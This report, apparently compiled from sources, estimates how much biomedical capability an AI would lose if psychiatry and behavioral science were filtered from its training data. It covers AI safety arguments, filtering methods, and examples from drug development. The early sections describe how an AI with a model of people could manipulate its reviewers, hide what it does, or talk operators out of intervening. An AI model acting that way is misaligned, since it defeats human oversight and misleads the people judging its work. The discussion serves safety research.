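# The capability cost of excluding psychiatry and behavioral neuroscience from a biomedical AI

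## What would be removed from a biomedical AI, and why would anyone remove it?

A domain-restricted AI is one that its developers deliberately train on some subjects and not others, to limit what it can do. Several writers on AI safety have considered scientific systems of this kind that would know little or nothing about human minds. The hope is that they would be less able to manipulate people or to tailor their results to the people who judge them. In biomedicine, knowledge of minds comes mainly from psychiatry, clinical psychology and behavioral neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces behavior).

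Suppose a drug company asks such a system to design a drug for depression. The system was trained on texts about serotonin receptors, the blood-brain barrier and liver toxicity, but never on a description of depression. It could propose a molecule that binds a given receptor and reaches the brain, but someone else would have to choose the receptor, and the system could not assess whether a change in a patient was an improvement.

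### What a biomedical AI learns from

Most of the training text comes from published papers. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), a language model for medical text, was trained on 50.7 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of biomedical abstracts and articles and 2.8 billion tokens from 20 clinical datasets. An older model, BioBERT, was trained on 18 billion tokens of papers and 3.3 billion from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that includes many novels. A medical model's training text can therefore include general writing about people from sources unrelated to psychiatry.

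Health records and trial registries are smaller sources. The training data of *BioBigBird* (2026) include the de-identified records of over 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) used 101,145 records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, to train and test a model that estimates a trial's chance of success. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) used about ten times as many.

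Other training data represent molecules and proteins. *BioMatrix* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines these with English in one stream of tokens. A molecule becomes a string of characters, and the shape of a protein's backbone at each amino acid becomes one of 4,096 codes. The model then learns to predict the next token, whatever its type. Such sequences and structures contain almost nothing about minds, so an exclusion would not remove them.

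Pei and colleagues built BioMatrix on Qwen3, a general language model. Commercial developers work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the company's life-sciences model combines the coding and tool use of its general model, GPT-5.5, with stronger medicinal chemistry and genomics. A general model has learned a great deal about people from ordinary text. A developer who removed psychiatry only from the biomedical training data would leave that knowledge in place, so the exclusion makes sense only if it also covers the general text.

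### The argument against human models

The main argument for excluding knowledge of human minds from an AI comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant. The essay is about artificial general intelligence and does not discuss medicine. It uses "human models" to mean models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behavior and approval, along with models that imitate other aspects of human thinking. This report uses the term more broadly, to mean whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people think, feel, approve of or do.

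Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who ask an AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. The engineers first run the AI on invented city data. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and metrics in their favor. The engineers must now decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

Judges may approve a design because it is good or because it appeals to them. An AI that knows about transit but nothing about its judges can't aim at their approval, so if its design impresses them, the most likely reason is that the design is good. An AI with an accurate model of the judges can aim at their approval directly, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good design. The same approval is therefore weaker evidence that the second AI's design is good.

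Some invented numbers make the step plainer. Out of 100 candidate designs, let 50 be good, and let 45 of those look good to the judges. Suppose first that only 5 of the 50 bad designs look good, by accident. The chance that a good-looking design is good is then

P(good | looks good) = 45 / (45 + 5) = 90 percent.

If the AI models its judges and 25 of the bad designs look good, the chance that a good-looking design is actually good falls to 45 / (45 + 25), or about 64 percent, even though the judges are no less careful. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independence in the audit, because the AI's outputs and the judges' verdicts share more information when the AI models people. They compare it to an exam, where a score is good evidence of what a student knows if the student studied the material, but weaker evidence if the student studied past papers and may only have learned to pass.

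The calculation holds the number of good designs fixed at 50, but an AI that understands passengers might well produce more good designs, which would offset some of the loss. The argument also assumes that people judge the AI's work. In early drug discovery, the test is often a laboratory assay that measures whether a compound binds its target, and persuasive writing cannot change the result. The concern about audits is therefore weakest for chemistry and stronger for work that people assess by reading it, such as a trial protocol, a review of the evidence or a recommendation to test a compound in patients.

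Removing human models does not fully solve the problem either. If engineers reject every design in which they find a flaw, adjust the system and try again, they gradually select for flaws they cannot find. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but they expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it operates only between versions of the system, not at every step inside it.

The essay's argument about manipulation is more direct: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." An AI that has gone wrong might try to break into a secure system, hide what it is doing or talk its operators out of intervening. A good psychological model of people would help with each of these, because it can predict which mistakes people make, which loopholes they overlook and how they will react to what the AI does. A system that can predict a reviewer's objection can use the same model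 to work out how to avoid provoking it.

The essay also raises some less central worries. A programming error could make a system designed to pursue human preferences work against them, which would be worse than the same error in a system with preferences about puzzles. Other actors could use threats to extort a system that holds accurate human values. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be capable of suffering. Predicting people might also give rise to agent-like parts inside the system, although Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

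*Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use, because human preferences are the usual source of information about what would be useful. It adds that modeling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, and that even tasks that seem independent of people leak some information about the people who set them. The essay presents its arguments as less than decisive, and it drew a long series of replies, including a debate between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah in August 2021.

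*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways an AI design can be uncompetitive. One of the designs it assesses is STEM AI, a model that would learn only from science, engineering and mathematics problems. A design has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals can use the training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do.

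### From general AI to medicine

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He said he might make one exception, for AIs trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as they were not trained on text from the internet or to the point where they start talking or planning.

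MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes a more detailed version, in which a weak AI would read medical papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about human psychology or the larger world. MIRI wants the translation step because papers contain traces of the people who wrote them. The training data of *BioBigBird* illustrate the difficulty, because its developers kept only the introduction and conclusion of each article, where scientists usually argue that their work matters.

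MIRI lists human psychology, computer programming and AI research among the subjects that would make an AI dangerous sooner if it mastered them. It expects that excluding them would only delay the danger, because a system that kept improving at medicine would eventually start to infer how the wider world works from the facts it was taught. MIRI would prefer that nobody try this approach.

*Behaviorist genie*, an older entry in the online AI safety encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that is not allowed to model minds beyond a permitted class of simple models. The entry calls this "a very severe restriction", and a reader commented that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety.

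None of these proposals mentions psychiatry. Its removal is an inference from them, because a developer who wanted a medical AI without knowledge of human psychology would have to decide how to handle the branches of medicine that study it. The proposals rest on argument and report no trial in which a system trained this way was less manipulative.

### How developers remove a subject

Developers can remove a subject by data filtering, which means taking material out of the training data before the model learns from it. They first divide knowledge into a forget domain, which the model should lose, and a retain domain, which it should keep. They then label the text, drop what belongs to the forget domain and train the model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Their program searched each document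 for terms on a blocklist, and about 92 percent of the documents passed without further review. In the two-stage version of the filter, a document with two or more listed terms went on to a classifier, a small model that estimated from the whole text whether it belonged to the forget domain. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. A filter for psychiatry would need that second stage because "depression" can also mean a dip in an electrocardiogram. Existing subject labels could help, such as the MeSH terms (the subject headings of the US National Library of Medicine) in the records of the corpus behind *Beyond Captions* (2026), which holds more than six million full-text articles. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared document filtering, which drops whole texts, with token filtering, which acts only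 on the words and word fragments that carry the unwanted subject. In token filtering, the model either reads those tokens without learning to predict them or sees a placeholder instead. If a paper spends nine pages on a receptor and one paragraph on mood, token filtering could keep the nine pages even where document filtering would drop the whole paper.

### Three widths of exclusion

The material to be removed is mental content, meaning text or data about thoughts, moods, symptoms, behavior, personality or social life, as opposed to cells, receptors and organs. Medicine has no clear boundary between the two, so how much capability an exclusion removes depends on how wide it is. The three widths below are specific to this report and do not appear in the proposals above.

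- The **narrow exclusion** removes psychotherapy, personality and social psychology, and patients' accounts of their inner life.
- The **middle exclusion** removes all of that, and also psychiatric diagnoses, symptoms and rating scales. A rating scale is a scored questionnaire or interview that turns symptoms into a number.
- The **wide exclusion** removes everything in the middle exclusion, and also animal behavior, cognitive neurology (the study of how brain damage affects language, memory and thought) and behavioral measures in the rest of medicine.

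Six borderline texts show where the lines fall.

| Text | Narrowest exclusion that removes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of a dopamine receptor | None | It describes the position of atoms in a protein. |
| Forced swim test in mice | Wide | It measures animal behavior: how long a mouse in water stops struggling. |
| Manual for a depression scale | Middle | It lists psychiatric symptoms and explains how to score them. |
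| Report on aphasia (loss of language) after a stroke | Wide | It belongs to cognitive neurology. |
| Psychotherapy transcript | Narrow | It records a patient's inner life and a therapist's attempts to change it. |
| Pain diary in a cancer trial | Wide for the daily scores, narrow for written remarks about fear or mood | The scores are a behavioral measure outside psychiatry; the remarks are a personal account. |

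The pain diary is the hardest to classify. A document filter would have to keep or discard all of it, while a token filter could in principle keep the numbers and remove the remarks.

If the aim is to prevent manipulation, some texts are more worth removing than others. A psychotherapy transcript shows one person changing another's mind through conversation, which is close to the skill that Kumar and Garrabrant want a system to lack. A record of how long a mouse swims would do little to help an AI anticipate a reviewer. The narrow exclusion would therefore probably provide much of the safety benefit of removing medical text.

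There are still reasons for a wider exclusion. A paper on the forced swim test usually explains that researchers use it to screen antidepressants, and may also describe depression, so an AI can learn from animal research what the middle exclusion was meant to remove. Kumar and Garrabrant also think that, to the extent that human modeling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all.

Developers who have built filters set the boundaries to suit their own purposes. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the knowledge to remove because it was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their definition of medicine includes neurology but leaves out psychiatry, mental illness, psychology, and animal behavior and cognition. Their filter would therefore be meant to remove the aphasia report and keep the depression manual, while the middle exclusion would remove the manual and keep the report.

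## How much of biomedicine depends on knowledge of mind and behavior?

Mental disorders account for about 6 percent of the world's disease burden, and about 3 percent of recently approved drugs treat them. Neither figure covers the ways the rest of medicine uses knowledge of mind and behavior, such as asking cancer patients about fatigue or checking whether an asthma drug affects mood.

### Disease burden

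The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) is an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease. It measures this loss mainly in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. For an early death, researchers count the years the person would otherwise have lived. For illness, they multiply the number of people with a condition by a disability weight that represents its severity.

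*Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) attributes 171 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to mental disorders in 2023, or 6.1 percent of the total (uncertainty range 4.8 to 7.6 percent). Very little of this burden came from deaths. As a group, mental disorders were the leading cause of disability, accounting for 17.3 percent of it. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) ranks low back pain, depressive disorders and anxiety disorders as the three largest single causes of disability.

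The 6.1 percent leaves out some of the harm. The GBD counts suicide as an injury and treats only one mental disorder, anorexia nervosa, as a direct cause of death. It also puts substance use disorders in a separate category, which accounted for 3.16 percent of all DALYs among people aged 20 to 24 in 2021, according to *The global burden of mental and substance use disorders among adolescents*. When a person with schizophrenia dies of heart disease, the death counts toward heart disease. Such deaths are common. *Importance of providing pharmaceutical care for patients using psychotropic medicines* cites an estimate that people with mental disorders lose about 14.7 years of potential life, mainly to physical diseases.

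Neurological disease accounts for more DALYs than mental disorders. Steinmetz, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Global, regional, and national burden of disorders affecting the nervous system, 1990–2021*, attributed 443 million DALYs to 37 conditions in 2021. *Global Burden and Inequalities in Mental Disorders Across Countries and Territories* attributed 155.4 million DALYs to mental disorders that year, or 5.39 percent of all DALYs. That implies a total of about 2.88 billion and a neurological share of about 15 percent. Together the two groups account for just under 21 percent, or slightly less if autism, which both include, is counted only once.

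Even under the wide exclusion, an AI could still work on much of that fifth. The neurological conditions with the highest burden include stroke, meningitis and nerve damage from diabetes. The AI could study the clot that causes a stroke or the bacteria that cause meningitis, but it could not assess whether a stroke patient had recovered the ability to speak.

The burden estimates rely on material that the middle exclusion removes. Researchers identify cases through clinical evaluations or questionnaires that follow psychiatric manuals, and their model of anxiety disorders uses the share of people who report worry in the Gallup World Poll. A restricted system could learn the 6.1 percent estimate but would have little basis for checking it.

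### Drugs, trials and papers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 55 novel drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024. Three of those 105 drugs treat psychiatric disorders: zuranolone for postpartum depression, gepirone for major depression, and a combination of xanomeline and trospium for schizophrenia. That is about 3 percent of the approvals, or half of psychiatric disorders' share of disease burden.

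Psychiatric drugs often fail in trials, so the number of approvals can understate how much effort companies put into developing them. The share of drugs now in development would be a better guide to that effort. Either way, each drug counts under the disease it is meant to treat, so a weight-loss drug that causes depression counts as a metabolic drug.

The figure is higher in trial registries. Vodicka and colleagues examined nearly 100,000 trials registered between 2007 and 2013 and found that about 27 percent used at least one patient-reported outcome. These outcomes are measurements that come directly from the patient, such as ratings of pain, fatigue or mood. The count includes some questionnaires with little mental content, such as those about how often a patient has heartburn, but excludes behavior that someone else records, such as a nurse's assessment of confusion.

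The obvious measure of this dependence in published papers is the share that the US National Library of Medicine indexes under its category for psychiatry and psychology. The share is easy to count on PubMed, the library's database of medical papers, but hard to interpret. The category includes dementia, delirium and sleep disorders, which are also listed as diseases of the nervous system. It also includes medication adherence, as a type of behavior, while quality of life belongs to other categories. Indexers label the main subjects of a paper, so a heart-drug trial that lists depression in a table of side effects may have no heading from the psychiatry and psychology category.

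The overlap with other diseases matters more for this question than the total. Let M be the set of papers with a mental heading and D the set with a heading for a non-mental disease. Two shares are then of interest:

- |M ∩ D| / |M| is the part of the mental literature that also concerns another disease.
- |M ∩ D| / |D| is the part of the literature on other diseases that a filter based on mental headings would remove.

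As an invented example, suppose the mental literature (M) has 1,000 papers, the literature on other conditions (D) has 10,000, and 300 papers belong to both. The overlap is 30 percent of M but 3 percent of D. A developer who wants to know how much the exclusion would damage general medicine needs the second figure. Conditions that the library lists in both categories, such as dementia, should be left out of D, or every paper about them will count as overlap.

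Labels for web text are even less helpful. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted French medical web pages into 15 classes to train a medical language model, and none of the classes is psychiatry. Advice on mental well-being falls in a class for patient education and lifestyle, along with diet, fitness, symptoms and self-care. A developer who dropped that class to remove psychology would also lose a lot of ordinary health advice.

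### Pain, sleep and delirium

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". No blood test or scan can replace the patient's report, so participants in painkiller trials usually rate their pain from 0 to 10.

Suzetrigine, which the FDA approved for acute pain in January 2025, shows how far an AI could get in drug development without knowledge of mind and behavior. The drug blocks a sodium channel in the nerve cells that carry pain signals to the spinal cord. An AI trained on channels and molecules could in principle propose such a compound and predict how tightly it would bind. But the evidence that it relieves pain came from patients' ratings of their pain over the 48 hours after surgery. In a later mid-stage trial in sciatica, pain fell by about two points on the scale in both the suzetrigine and placebo groups. An AI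 with no knowledge of how expectation and attention affect pain could report that result but would struggle to suggest what to change in the next trial.

Sleep medicine is easier to divide. Doctors diagnose sleep apnea by counting how often a person's breathing stops or becomes shallow, which involves no mental content. But the usual questionnaire for daytime sleepiness, the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, relies on people's own ratings of how likely they are to doze in eight everyday situations. Diagnosing insomnia depends even more on the patient's account, because a person can sleep for a normal number of hours and still have it.

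Delirium is sudden confusion that often follows surgery or severe infection. Doctors recognize it from the patient's behavior: attention drifts, the confusion comes and goes, and speech may stop making sense. Infections, sedatives and drugs that block acetylcholine (a chemical messenger) can cause it. An AI that did not know these signs could still recommend treatment for an infection, but it could miss the earliest evidence that the infection was getting worse or that a sedative was harming the patient.

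### Addiction and appetite

Hay and colleagues rank smoking as the third-largest risk factor for disease in the world. In high-income North America, drug use ranks first. An AI trained without material on mind and behavior could learn how tobacco smoke damages DNA and how opioids stop a person breathing. It would know much less about why people keep using tobacco and opioids, and most addiction treatments try to change those reasons.

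Obesity research also depends on behavior, even though its main endpoint is body weight. Many weight-loss drugs work by making people eat less. In animal studies, researchers weigh the food a mouse leaves and test whether it avoids food because it is full or because it feels ill. The wide exclusion removes that evidence. The system would still have data on the mouse's weight loss, but it could confuse a drug that reduces hunger with one that causes nausea.

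### Whether patients take the drug

Drugs work only if patients take them, and the World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that about half of patients with chronic diseases in rich countries do not take their medicines as prescribed.

This affects the size of a trial. Suppose that a drug improves a score by δ points in people who take it and by nothing in people who do not. If a fraction *a* of the treatment group takes it, the average improvement is *a*δ. The number of patients that a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect, so

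patients needed at adherence *a* = patients needed at full adherence / *a*².

If half the patients take the drug, the trial needs four times as many people.

In the VOICE trial in southern and eastern Africa, about 5,000 women received daily tablets or a vaginal gel to prevent HIV infection, and none of the products appeared to work. Adherence was close to 90 percent by the women's own reports, but laboratories found the drug in fewer than a third of blood samples. Tablets with the same ingredient had protected people in trials where more participants took them. A restricted AI could use a measured value of *a* in the formula above, but it would need some model of how people think and behave to predict that value before the trial, or to understand why women would report taking tablets that they had not taken.

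### Placebo and nocebo effects

A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from receiving treatment, not from the drug itself. In a nocebo effect, people feel worse because they expect a treatment to make them feel worse. Both affect trials well outside psychiatry.

The SAMSON trial measured the nocebo effect of statins, which lower cholesterol. It enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects. Over a year, they received four months of statin tablets, four months of placebo tablets and four months with no tablets, in random order. They scored their symptoms each day from 0 to 100. The average was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on statins. Compared with taking no tablets, placebo therefore produced about 90 percent of the increase in symptoms that patients had on statins.

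Without the concept of a nocebo effect, an AI might take the patients' original complaints as evidence of muscle damage and try to design a safer statin. The placebo results would correct that mistake, but someone must first think to include months with no tablets, because a trial that compared statins only with placebo would have found almost no difference and left the patients' symptoms unexplained.

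### Quality of life in cancer trials

Cancer trials can measure survival and tumor size without asking patients anything. But when two treatments extend life by about the same amount, the choice between them often depends on how patients feel during treatment.

A common questionnaire, the QLQ-C30, has 30 questions. Four are about feeling tense, worried, irritable or depressed, and two are about concentration and memory. Most of the others concern physical symptoms and daily activities. A token filter could split these questions much as it could split a pain diary. The overall quality-of-life rating is harder to separate, because a patient's answer may reflect nausea, worry or both.

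### Psychiatric side effects of other drugs

Rimonabant was a weight-loss drug that blocked the CB1 receptor, one of the receptors through which cannabis acts. The European Union approved it in 2006, but the FDA never did. In October 2008 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending sales because the drug about doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders, including depression, compared with placebo. European approval ended a few months later.

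Designing rimonabant draws mostly on subjects that a restricted AI would keep. The system could predict how the molecule binds the CB1 receptor, how long it stays in the blood and whether it enters the brain. Under the narrow and middle exclusions, it could also learn from animal studies that blocking CB1 reduces eating. It would lack the information that the same receptors help regulate mood, so it would have no basis for ranking a compound lower for blocking them.

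A developer could partly make up for this by requiring the drug to stay out of the brain. Novo Nordisk's monlunabant, a newer CB1 blocker, was designed to act mainly outside the brain. In a mid-stage trial reported in 2024, patients lost weight, but anxiety, irritability and sleep problems were still more common at higher doses. To judge whether a compound that partly enters the brain is safe enough, the designers need to know what those symptoms are and how serious they can become.

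The system might still detect the harm once patients started taking the drug. Developers could give it side effects as codes without their meanings. If code 417, which stands for depression, appears twice as often with the drug as with placebo, the system can report the difference. This works only if doctors asked about mood and recorded the answers consistently. The system also could not identify that codes for insomnia, tearfulness and loss of interest may describe the same problem.

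Montelukast, an asthma and allergy drug, is a less certain case. It blocks a receptor involved in inflammation, which does not suggest an effect on mood. In March 2020 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about serious mental health side effects, after reports that included suicides. The agency's own study of insurance claims had found no increased risk compared with inhaled steroids. The FDA still thought the warning was justified, partly because many patients with mild allergies could use other drugs. To decide this, it had to weigh unexplained reports of suicidal behavior against the relief of allergy symptoms.

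In 2009 the FDA added a boxed warning to varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of depression and suicidal behavior. These reports were hard to interpret because nicotine withdrawal can itself cause low mood and irritability. The EAGLES trial then randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers, roughly half of them with a current or past psychiatric disorder, to varenicline, the antidepressant bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo. Among people without a psychiatric disorder, 1.3 percent had a moderate or severe neuropsychiatric event on varenicline and 2.4 percent on placebo. Among people with a disorder, the rates were 6.5 percent on varenicline and 4.9 percent on placebo, a difference that could have arisen by chance. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016.

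Designing EAGLES required knowing which symptoms withdrawal causes, which symptoms would count as harm, and why people with a psychiatric history needed a separate group. An AI given only opaque labels could not have made these design choices, though it could have compared the four treatments afterward.

### How regulators look for suicidality

In draft guidance from 2012, the FDA asked companies to question trial participants directly about suicidal thoughts and behavior rather than wait for them to volunteer this. The request covered psychiatric drugs, epilepsy drugs and other neurological drugs that act on the brain. It also covered several products outside psychiatry and neurology, including weight-loss drugs, smoking-cessation drugs and the acne treatment isotretinoin.

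The guidance had 11 categories for the answers, ranging from a passive wish to be dead, through thoughts with a method or a plan, to preparation, attempts and completed suicide. Attempts that the person stops and attempts that somebody else interrupts are separate categories, as is self-injury without any wish to die. These distinctions depend on what the person intended, so two patients who take the same number of tablets may belong in different categories.

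A restricted AI could remind a company to administer the questionnaire, since that is only a procedural rule. It could not reliably classify an ambiguous answer or tell when a new drug outside the listed groups needed the same checks. Human safety staff could do this work, as they do now, but it would take their time, and any warning an AI might have given before patients received the drug would be lost.

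### Weight-loss drugs and mood

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide and liraglutide mimic a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and acts on parts of the brain that control appetite. When the FDA approved some of them for weight loss, their labels carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior. The warning was based on experience with older weight-loss drugs and did not appear on the labels of GLP-1 drugs approved for diabetes.

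KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* describes a 2023 Reuters review that found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts since 2010 in patients taking these or similar medicines. This count cannot show whether the drugs increase the risk, because some patients would have had suicidal thoughts anyway and many cases go unreported.

The FDA began a fuller investigation in July 2023. Its first review of the trials found no link, but suicidal behavior was so rare in any one trial that the estimate was very uncertain. The agency therefore combined 91 placebo-controlled trials, which had 107,910 patients in total, 60,338 on a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 on placebo. At a hypothetical rate of one event per 1,000 people, a drug that doubled the risk would add only about one event in a trial with 1,000 people in each group. In the combined trials, the same drug would produce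 about 121 events, compared with 48 on placebo.

The combined analysis found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. The FDA also compared intentional self-harm in 2.24 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it again found no increase. In January 2026, the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound (FDA, 2026).

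This is good evidence against a large effect across the people studied. It is weaker for people with serious mental illness, because the main trials of semaglutide for obesity excluded those with recent major depression or a past suicide attempt. Insurance claims can record self-harm that led to treatment, but not suicidal thoughts that patients kept private.

An unnecessary warning can also do harm. HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for clinicians, suggests that the old labels may have made some patients hesitant to take the drugs, or led people to blame the drugs for symptoms they already had. A system without knowledge of mind and behavior could therefore overlook the psychiatric risks of a drug like rimonabant, or be unable to clear a drug like semaglutide of suspected ones.

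### What each exclusion would remove

The losses begin at different widths. Each column below lists only what that exclusion adds to the one before it.

| Area | Narrow exclusion | Middle exclusion | Wide exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric side effects | Patients' descriptions of what changed | Names of the reactions, rating scales and suicidality categories | Animal tests of anxiety and sedation |
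| Addiction | Accounts of craving | Diagnoses of dependence and withdrawal | Drug-seeking in animals, and records of use |
| Appetite and obesity | Accounts of hunger | Eating disorders | Food intake |
| Pain | Accounts of living with pain | Depression and anxiety scores in pain trials | Pain scores |
| Sleep | Accounts of poor sleep | Insomnia as a diagnosis | Sleepiness scores |
| Delirium | Patients' memories of it | The diagnosis, if the filter follows psychiatric manuals | Tests of attention |
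| Adherence | Research on beliefs about medicines | Little more | Reports and records of missed doses |
| Placebo and nocebo effects | Psychological research on expectation | Evidence from psychiatric trials | Self-reported symptoms in other trials |
| Quality of life in cancer | Written remarks about fear or mood | Questions on worry and depression | The remaining questions on symptoms and daily life |

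The narrow exclusion leaves most drug-safety knowledge intact, because an AI can learn that rimonabant caused depression without psychotherapy transcripts. The middle exclusion removes that fact, and the loss affects every company whose drugs might alter mood, including those that have never worked on psychiatric disorders.

A developer might try to preserve an AI's knowledge of drug safety by keeping papers about side effects, but these also describe depression, as papers on the forced swim test can. If a token filter removed the descriptions of symptoms and kept the pharmacology, the AI might learn that Europe withdrew rimonabant but not that psychiatric side effects, including depression, were the reason.

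## Can drugs for the brain be discovered without knowledge of behavior?

Rimonabant's developers wanted to reduce body weight, and the drug's effect on mood was a side effect. Psychiatric drugs, by contrast, are meant to change mood, thought or behavior. Even so, much of the work on drugs for the central nervous system (CNS, the brain and spinal cord) is ordinary chemistry and physiology. A restricted AI could do that work well, but it would have trouble choosing what a drug should act on and judging whether it works.

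### Where mental content enters

A conventional project begins with a target, usually a protein that the drug should activate or block. Chemists look for a molecule that binds the target, check that it gets into the brain and test it in animals. Phase 1 trials then establish a tolerable dose in a small number of people. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug benefits patients, and phase 3 trials test whether that benefit holds in larger groups.

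| Stage | Question | Mental content needed | Narrowest exclusion that impairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Which protein should the drug act on? | Evidence that links the protein to a disorder | Middle |
| Molecule | Does the compound bind the target and little else? | None | None |
| Brain entry | Does enough of it reach the brain? | None | None |
| Animal tests | Does it do anything useful in a living animal? | Animal behavior | Wide |
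| Phase 1 | What dose is safe, and does it affect the brain as intended? | Psychiatric side effects and cognitive tests | Middle for the side effects, wide for the tests |
| Phases 2 and 3 | Do patients get better? | Diagnoses and rating scales | Middle |

Ulotaront, an experimental schizophrenia drug, is an example of what the two unaffected stages produce. *Ulotaront* (Achtyes, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) reports that the drug reaches half its maximum effect on the TAAR1 receptor at 0.14 micromoles per liter. It has no appreciable effect on the D2 dopamine receptor, which existing antipsychotics block. In mice, its concentration in the brain was at least four times that in the blood. An AI could learn to predict all these results from chemical structures and laboratory data.

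In *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, Zhu (2021) writes that before a company tests whether a drug helps patients, it should establish that the drug reaches its site of action, binds the target there, and changes what the target does. To check these points, researchers can measure the drug in spinal fluid, use a radioactive tracer in a PET scan to see how much of the target it occupies, and record brain waves with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Zhu cites a review of 44 programs at Pfizer, of which 10 advanced from phase 2 to phase 3. Eight of the 14 programs with evidence on all three points advanced, compared with none of the 12 with partial or no evidence. In 43 percent of cases, the company could not tell whether it had tested its hypothesis adequately.

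A restricted AI could therefore help companies avoid running trials of drugs that barely act on their targets, which is a common and expensive kind of failure. The Pfizer figures come from one company, though, and count progress to phase 3, not approval. Zhu also warns that a change in brain waves does not necessarily predict that patients will improve.

Choosing the target is harder. Researchers compare the genes, brain scans or tissue taken after death of people with and without a disorder, and each comparison starts from a diagnosis. Researchers also work backward from drugs that already help patients. An AI trained without information about schizophrenia would have no basis for selecting the D2 receptor over thousands of other proteins in the brain.

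### Drugs that came from watching patients

Early psychiatric drugs were in use before researchers knew their molecular targets. Chemists at the French company Rhône-Poulenc made chlorpromazine in 1950 while working on antihistamines. The surgeon Henri Laborit gave it to patients before operations and noticed that they became calm and strangely indifferent to their surroundings. In 1952 the psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker tried it in people with psychosis, and their agitation and delusions eased. Researchers did not show until the 1970s that drugs of this kind work mainly by blocking dopamine receptors.

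Iproniazid was a tuberculosis drug. In the early 1950s, doctors in New York saw that patients who took it became cheerful and energetic, sometimes before their lungs had improved much, and by 1957 psychiatrists were using it for depression. It blocks an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and related chemical messengers, which helped direct antidepressant research toward those messengers for decades.

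A restricted AI that designs a new D2 blocker would therefore rely on Laborit's observation without having access to it. This approach can work, because people can use knowledge of behavior to choose the target without giving that knowledge to the AI. But it limits the AI to targets that people have already connected to a disorder. According to Achtyes and colleagues, drugs for schizophrenia have relied mainly on D2 for 70 years, and about a third of patients do not respond to them.

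The first schizophrenia drug that does not work through the D2 receptor also came from an observation in patients. Xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors, which normally respond to acetylcholine. In the 1990s, researchers at 17 sites in the United States and Canada compared daily doses of 75, 150 and 225 mg with placebo in patients with Alzheimer's disease. *Beyond dopamine*, a review of new schizophrenia drugs, reports that cognitive scores improved most at the highest dose. Patients also had fewer hallucinations and became less suspicious and agitated, with greater improvement at higher doses. *Xanomeline-trospium*, another review, calls this second effect unexpected. The researchers detected it because they had included a scale of behavioral symptoms alongside the cognitive test.

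Nausea, vomiting and diarrhea made the higher doses hard to tolerate, and the developers gave up on the drug. Work in mice and monkeys still supported the idea behind it, and by 2007 researchers had set out a "muscarinic hypothesis of schizophrenia", as *Novel opportunities for treating complex neuropsychiatric and neurocognitive conditions* recounts. In a 2008 trial of 20 patients, symptoms improved on xanomeline. *New and emerging treatments for schizophrenia* points out a weakness in the trial's design: everyone took placebo for the first week, so patients who then switched to the drug may have noticed the difference.

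The solution to xanomeline's side effects involved no knowledge of the mind. *Evidence of trospium's ability to mitigate cholinergic adverse events related to xanomeline* attributes them to muscarinic receptors outside the brain. Trospium, an existing drug, blocks those receptors but does not cross the blood-brain barrier, so it can counteract xanomeline in the gut without changing its effect in the brain. The combination beat placebo in a phase 2 trial with 182 patients and then in phase 3, and the FDA approved it in September 2024.

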